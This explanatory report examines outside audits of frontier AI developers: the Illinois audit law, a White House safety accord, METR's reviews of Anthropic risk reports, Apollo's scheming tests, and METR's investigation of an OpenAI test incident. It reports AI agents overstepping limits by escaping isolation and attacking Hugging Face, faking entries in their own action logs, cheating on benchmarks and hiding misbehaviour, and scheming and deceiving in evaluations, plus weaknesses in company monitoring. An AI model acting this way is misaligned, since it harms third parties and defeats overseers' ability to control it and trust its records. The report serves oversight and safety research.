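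American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that starting with disclosure suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a published framework doesn't show whether the company followed it. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had also wanted outside audits in the two earlier laws, but neither final law included them.

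Illinois brought back the requirement for outside audits in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls.

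The audit amounts to a compliance review because the law requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so breaking a promise in the framework can also break the law. An auditor who checks compliance with the law therefore has to check whether the developer kept those promises. The report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to have the audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one.

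The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict copying or note-taking. It may also redact the published report to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general's copy is redacted too, whereas the EU's AI Office receives each model's safety report in full unless national security law prevents it.

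This job would be harder for evaluators to qualify for than the European one. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and be competent to perform the audit, which includes having experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models. METR and Apollo have the experts but little record of auditing to those standards, whereas a large accounting firm could bring in either one as a contractor.

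The financial rules are clearer than Europe's, and in one way looser. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit if neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. Apollo could therefore charge a fee. A firm that earned most of its income from auditing one developer arguably could too, although it would have trouble showing under the EU Code that it was not financially dependent on that developer.

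### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The agreement included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies had no deadlines until the White House published some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

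The Accord could create work for auditors a year before Illinois does. How useful the audits are will depend heavily on whom the companies hire and what they ask them to check. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, alleges a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Desai has a commercial interest in the issue because Schellman sells AI assurance services, but the question is fair, since an accounting firm and a specialist evaluator could both call their work an external audit.

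The Accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding. Illinois would let developers comply with its law by following designated federal rules, if those rules included substantially equivalent audits and incident reporting. A federal version of the Accord that met these conditions could therefore replace the Illinois audit, but a promise to hire an auditor would not be enough.

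The companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, but they have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls. An auditor who starts on time may spend the first month without a finished standard to audit against.

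## What did METR find when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports?

The closest thing to a published compliance finding by a specialist evaluator comes from METR's reviews of a series of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic argued that its models posed little danger of a certain kind, and METR checked the argument. Most reviews assessed only whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, but the last one focused on a threshold in the company's own safety framework.

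### The pilot

Anthropic wrote its first risk report for practice. Its framework would require a written case about misaligned models only once a model passed a capability threshold that none had yet reached (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). The report covered *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in the code it writes or poisoning the data that will train its successors.

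Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. It thought the model couldn't reliably complete complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, or reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them. It also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), after about two months' work. It had read the unredacted draft, a critical review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the company's autonomy threshold. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

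METR then wrote down the assumptions its judgement depended on, as an auditor might, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had trained the model to quietly lose a capability that the framework tracks. METR asked the company to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object, and it arranged to interview employees who hadn't yet seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could also approach other people privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account didn't substantially conflict with the company's.

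The checklist led to the most important correction in the review. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and people or software can read this *chain of thought* for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Bowman and colleagues say that the exercise also supported training changes meant to make the company's models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

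METR still disagreed significantly with Anthropic about the model's chain of thought. It thought Opus 4 could be doing bad reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, which would make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model wasn't behaving well in tests only because it recognised them. Neither point changed the verdict, mainly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough for METR to worry much.

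An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in between, so anyone who counted only the published criticisms would underestimate how much METR found.

### Claude Opus 4.6

METR dealt with that problem in its next review by publishing two versions. Anthropic sent it a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, METR sent back a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic revised the report by 3 March. METR advises readers to start with the first version of the review, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. After the revisions, METR withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones. One of the significant criticisms was that Anthropic should specify more clearly what abilities a model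 would need for sabotage, ideally as testable claims.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had seen the five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. However, it said it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it couldn't have been available when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

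METR had two main objections. The first concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, which relied heavily on artificial scenarios that METR expected the model to recognise as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR had counted 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's time-horizon tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in exactly the same way. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 showed no sign of faking good behaviour when given the prompts from a well-known paper on the subject, but behaved more suspiciously when the experimenters reworded them. METR took this as a hint that training had taught the model to handle those particular prompts. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

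The other objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do by itself, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the risk report, none of them believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But when METR checked the system card, the technical document published with the model, it found that three of the 16 had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but couldn't tell how much.

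Anyone who compared the two documents could have caught this without knowing machine learning, and auditors routinely make such comparisons. METR's technical knowledge mattered more in its private exchanges with Anthropic. For instance, Anthropic told METR that its experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a second task had some methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

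Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not. For confidentiality, METR removed only some detail about how the model's training had changed. METR said it wanted future agreements to let the company redact sensitive information but not block publication.

### The February report on automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered sabotage and other dangers. One section argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section in May and was much harsher than before. It said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

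The staff survey was again the main problem. METR objected that it was too small, that the answer options were too coarse and that the framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at estimating this sort of thing. Anthropic had also miscounted, treating one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, when AI might speed research up dangerously long before that.

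METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the report. It relied on evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published an updated review to cover the changes. That *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

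METR judged that the risk was low but that Anthropic's written argument was not good enough to show it. Reporting both judgements was more useful than giving a single pass or fail, because Anthropic would have passed if the framework required only low risk and failed if it required an adequate written argument.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It covered part of the August 2026 risk report and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto this review as well, but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the company's checks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, also had the authority to request an external review of the August report, but hadn't done so when Mowshowitz commented on the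 report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### The August report on automated research

In February, METR accused Anthropic of overlooking a possibility that had become the main issue by August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for Anthropic's products and internal systems. Anthropic publicly estimated the resulting speedup at less than twofold but was less certain privately.

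In its review of 5 November, METR judged that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR was saying that the models might have crossed the threshold when Anthropic had told the public they hadn't. It didn't accuse the company of breaking its framework.

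According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because METR's figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the speed of research anywhere near that precisely. An auditor who compared 1.97 with 2 and reported that Anthropic was below the threshold would have misled readers, even though the arithmetic was correct. However, 1.97 describes a single indicator, so it can't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

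METR's verdict on the July models also became public 16 weeks after the date it referred to. Anthropic may be doubling its pace of research, so the models in use by November could be quite different.

### How METR measured the acceleration

In most of the earlier reviews, METR had criticised a case Anthropic had built. This time it also made its own measurement, published the same day as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa adds that METR worked only from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models itself.

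To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees first got access to it, so that it could include models Anthropic never released on the same timeline. It compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | What it measures |
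|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's index scores after October 2025, compared with before |
| 1.1–2.9 times | The same comparison under other choices about how to do the analysis |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison when the analysis includes other developers' models |
| About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | METR's overall judgement of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks |
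| About 12 times | How much faster staff said the best internal model made their own work |

The confidence interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty. It allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR thought most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about equally well. It suggested that the figure in the third row might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

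Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the unreleased internal models made this explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders could not have discovered this by waiting for each release.

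The figure of 12 is the least reliable. Brinsa explains that it comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. It also measures something different. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried many more. But a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the results may be useless.

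METR then tried to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It thought other factors had probably been important in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. Bot Mutiny reports that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

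### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The meaning of a factor of two depends on what Anthropic measures and what baseline it uses. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the test for "dramatically accelerated progress" in the version of the framework that took effect in July. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress in capabilities to run at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automating research is the cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

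Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the private evidence. Based on what was published, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic was more cautious, saying in a filing to sell shares to the public, released earlier the same week, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

They could disagree even if they accepted all of METR's numbers. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the framework uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI made much difference. Anthropic's progress was rather slow during part of METR's comparison period. If the company had once sustained a faster rate, it would have to progress at more than twice METR's baseline to cross the threshold.

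The role of AI can also be read in two ways. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. On a strict reading, AI must produce the whole doubling, so 1.7 isn't enough. Cotra's reading requires that overall progress double and that AI plausibly be the cause, so a doubling mostly due to AI could well count.

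Cotra's reading seems closer to the wording, but a compliance reviewer would have to settle these points with Anthropic before looking at any evidence. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is so wide that the result could easily depend on which definitions are used.

### What METR couldn't publish

Redactions had been a minor issue in the first two reviews. In the pilot, METR found them reasonable on balance. In March, it thought publishing the five redacted passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk. It also pointed out that one passage redacted to protect "intellectual property" contained none, though it was commercially sensitive.

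In the November assessment, by contrast, METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it couldn't describe included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

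Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason if the worry is that AI progress is becoming too fast. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its safety framework, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledged that they leave the public depending on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

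METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it all together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, as well as its honesty. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence does. That may be so, but someone else could find the same ambiguous evidence weaker.

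Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's conclusion to a general audience the same day. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward and now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They treated METR's estimate as important evidence even though they couldn't inspect most of what it was based on.

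Anthropic also narrowed the assessment. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check about halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR rightly told its readers, but it couldn't insist on completing the check, whereas an auditor under the Illinois law could.

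METR also disclosed its own possible conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How much METR took on trust

When METR published the pilot review in 2025, it said that it had needed to assume good faith in many of Anthropic's answers and that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. For example, METR asked the right question about the chain of thought, but it relied on Anthropic to investigate and report that the company's first answer had been wrong. If Anthropic had repeated that answer, METR would have had only one employee interview to check it against.

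METR also had to rely on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These estimates helped show that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic explained its methods, but METR couldn't directly verify the results.

METR has been better at finding weak arguments than at checking whether safeguards work in practice. In March, METR found that Anthropic's monitoring covered only about 10% of the activity it was meant to cover in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and recommended raising this to nearly 100%. It also recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring, its checks on training environments and its reviews of new code by trying to defeat them. Those are sensible suggestions, but in a compliance review the auditor would have to run some of the tests or watch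 someone else run them.

By November METR had many more interviews and much more data, so it could compare what people told it with internal records. That makes honest mistakes easier to catch, but a dishonest company could still decline a request or choose which records to hand over, and METR had no power to search for the rest.

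## What have other METR and Apollo investigations shown about developers' practices?

METR's reviews of Anthropic began with arguments the company had written. In their other investigations, METR and Apollo Research usually began with the models, so most of their findings are about what models can do and how they behave. Some are about how developers run tests and monitor their own systems, and very few are about whether a developer kept a written commitment.

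### What agents inside the companies could do

After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR thought a convincing assessment of sabotage by AI inside a developer might need much closer cooperation from the developer. By then, METR (2025) was planning regular assessments of whether the leading companies together posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of their AI. The first was the *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

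METR assessed whole companies so that it could repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for each model release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two good reasons to look beyond a finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

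Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited chain of thought. Each also told METR privately how its staff used AI, how it monitored its agents and how fast its models were improving. METR wanted to know whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission.

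To test whether the agents had the means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the agents did best when their progress was easy to check, and could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which an agent would need to stay hidden.

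To assess motive, METR collected incidents from companies' published documents and private reports, and from its own tests. METR rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its bounds and how hard the agent had tried to conceal this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or broke rules to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

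METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons on software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would have grown almost fivefold between the end of METR's assessment and late November, so METR's conclusion about what the agents could not do may already be out of date.

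### What Apollo's scheming tests showed

METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, but Apollo's best-known work consists largely of them. Apollo puts a model in a situation where acting covertly would help it, then watches what it does. These tests can reveal behaviour that is too rare or well hidden to appear in ordinary use, but the model may detect that the situation is artificial.

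OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo that shows both the value of the method and its main weakness. The researchers built 26 tests for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. They trained two OpenAI models against a single type of covert behaviour and measured the effect across all 26 tests. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

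These are large improvements, but the researchers thought some of the drop probably came from the models becoming more aware of their situation. o4-mini mentioned that it might be in a test 0.9% of the time before the training and 5.5% afterwards. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's chief executive (Hobbhahn, 2025), explains that covert behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. In an experimental OpenAI training run that included no safety training, the awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

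A developer could therefore keep a promise to test for scheming, get an excellent score and still not know how its model behaves when the model thinks it isn't being tested. The study mainly provides evidence about models, but it also shows a developer letting outsiders test one of its training methods and publishing the unfavorable part of the result.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that the main focus of its scheming research had moved from evaluations to the "Science of Scheming", which studies whether and how future models will come to scheme. Evaluations became the second priority because Apollo believes that testing current models can't show what the next generation will do.

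### How well the companies watched their agents

In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR thought that monitoring the most advanced models' reasoning was likely to work, because the models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. In two three-week exercises, one inside Anthropic and one inside OpenAI, researchers tried to defeat the companies' monitoring and found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

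The report doesn't rank the companies, so a customer or regulator could do little with its finding that quality varied. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, and any of them could have left the pilot without METR announcing it. Each company received a private report, so the companies may have learned more about their own practices than the public did.

METR's confidence in monitoring rested partly on companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A company can make such a statement honestly and still leave out pressure that nobody intended, as Anthropic had found with Claude Opus 4.

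METR had been collecting similar answers from OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI completed for GPT-5. The checklist made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, OpenAI updated its answers to questions from the *Frontier Risk Report*. It also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought and a version with fewer safeguards.

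Cheating was a problem in the test of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, as described earlier. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI had noticed and reported several incidents. METR found this reassuring because it thought a company that catches these faults would probably catch worse ones too. It partly credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use, its decision not to train against the chain of thought, and its willingness to share incidents.

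The argument depends on models remaining bad at hiding things, as METR itself said. METR might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to evade detection. It added that an ordinary test before release couldn't settle whether this had happened, because such tests don't provide deep enough access to the company's internal systems.

METR published that evaluation on 26 June. OpenAI later said that this was also the day one of its models first gained administrator access to an internal system that agents used to install software. What followed arose from a test, so METR's favourable remarks about the monitoring of internal deployments weren't necessarily wrong, but they didn't cover how OpenAI supervised its tests.

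### The Hugging Face investigation

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, several AI models OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be hacked in the way the instructions require. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

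OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark would score them. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

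Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation working with METR under contract, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had seven questions to answer:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had received
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
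- whether the benchmark itself contributed

OpenAI asked for the last question. The day before METR reached its agreement with the company, it had published a more ambitious proposal for such investigations. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The proposal also covered how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, both of which were outside the scope of the OpenAI investigation.

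The team began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, and METR didn't know how much was missing. To check, METR drew a random sample of agents' messages on its second visit and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and METR could find the sender's transcript for only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

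METR had already asked for broader data, but it had also offered to publish with what it had and explain the gaps. OpenAI at first chose to have METR publish with the existing data, because collecting everything would take substantial time. After METR showed how much was missing, OpenAI assembled a far more complete set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the rest to a particular agent.

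This is very close to how an auditor would check whether a deployment register is complete, and it is the best published evidence that a specialist evaluator can do that kind of work. It also changed the findings. METR discovered only on the third visit that some agents had successfully faked entries in the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained such entries, though all the ones METR found were small and obvious experiments. Auditors of AI companies would normally use system logs to check what people tell them, but they may also have to establish that the AI hasn't altered the logs.

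METR couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so it gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught its analysis agents making errors and interpreting the transcripts too charitably. It saw no sign that they had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

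### What the incident showed about OpenAI's process

The investigation revealed much less about OpenAI than about its agents. METR agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how well the company investigated the incident, or its plans to prevent another one. The timeline still contains some useful facts, most of which came from OpenAI.

On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in the internal system they used to install software, which triggered a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages agents had left there. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and within a day the new agents were communicating again.

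Anyone reviewing the company's process would want to know who approved the restart, whether they knew about the earlier messages, and whether anyone had checked that agents could no longer leave new messages. METR's terms kept it from pursuing these questions. If the decision to restart was wrong, the reason could have been that there was no procedure, that staff ignored one, or that they followed a bad one. Only ignoring a procedure would clearly be a compliance failure, and the published timeline is consistent with all three explanations.

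The scoring also raises a question about the quality of OpenAI's tests. The agents worked hard to deceive a checker that they thought would read their transcripts, but METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set one up. An agent could therefore have earned a perfect score by cheating. Unless staff caught the cheating later, the benchmark would have overstated how well the models could hack in the intended way. A developer that uses such results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to know which successes came from cheating.

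OpenAI examined its failed safeguards in its own report, published the same day as METR's, and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the main findings. METR hadn't seen that report before publication and didn't check its claims. METR's report told the public what the agents did, but the explanation of why nobody stopped them came only from OpenAI and its advisers.

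Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this incident, since it arose much earlier in development. This seems right, particularly because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An evaluator that tested only models meant for release might never have heard of the incident.

### Did the developers keep their written commitments?

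METR came closest to this question with OpenAI in 2025, when it reviewed the company's methods for testing gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI was planning to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone train it further for harmful purposes. The company did some of that training itself to see whether an attacker could push the model over the "High" thresholds for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR had no say on whether publishing the weights was a good idea (METR, 2025).

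METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight, presumably because it considered one only partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations for bringing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six for additional tests.

OpenAI did better on the six recommendations that METR considered most urgent, fully adopting five. One concerned ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test except ProtocolQA, three of the four, so much could depend on that one result. OpenAI ran further checks, fixed problems that had made scores on an earlier version too high, and tested all the models again.

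OpenAI only partly followed one urgent recommendation, which was to set out clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It first replied that it used a "holistic process" that took into account test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. It also asked METR to remove a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft on this point, because it considered the draft confidential.

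OpenAI's framework explicitly allows for holistic judgement, so none of this means that the company broke it. But without seeing the thresholds, METR couldn't have confirmed that OpenAI had applied them correctly. An outsider also couldn't tell whether the company had kept to a fixed standard or adjusted it after seeing the results. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers share their current thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each round of tests.

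In its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR did judge the model against a written threshold. It didn't believe that the model had reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had made the stronger claim that the model hadn't reached even the lower threshold, High, but METR's published summary didn't address that claim. METR's judgement supports OpenAI's position on Critical, but it isn't much of an independent check, because METR considered its own time-horizon measurements unreliable and relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress.

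In 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card that May. It released a later version and said the underlying problem, that the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions, had been largely fixed by further training.

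The episode shows that an evaluator's warning can reach the public, but it reveals little about compliance. Anthropic's framework required a case about misalignment only for more capable models, so the company could have deployed the early version without writing one, despite Apollo's results. Apollo's published assessment also covered only the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of the repair.

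Apollo should be able to follow such a repair more closely in its current work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, assessing models during training, testing and internal use. They will look for attempts by models to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo thinks developers must be able to show that training didn't encourage such attempts, that strong tests found no tendency towards them, that none occurred in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind them. Apollo could investigate the claim about tendencies largely by testing models, but it would need the company's own records to check the claims about training and internal use. If a developer wrote these claims into its safety framework, checking them would be part of a compliance review.

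## What can evaluators learn by comparing published frameworks?

Anyone can compare developers' safety frameworks without permission, because developers publish them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the frameworks of twelve developers side by side. The first edition, from August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR published another edition in March 2025 and the latest in December 2025. By then the list included Meta, Microsoft, the Emirati technology group G42 and the South Korean internet company Naver.

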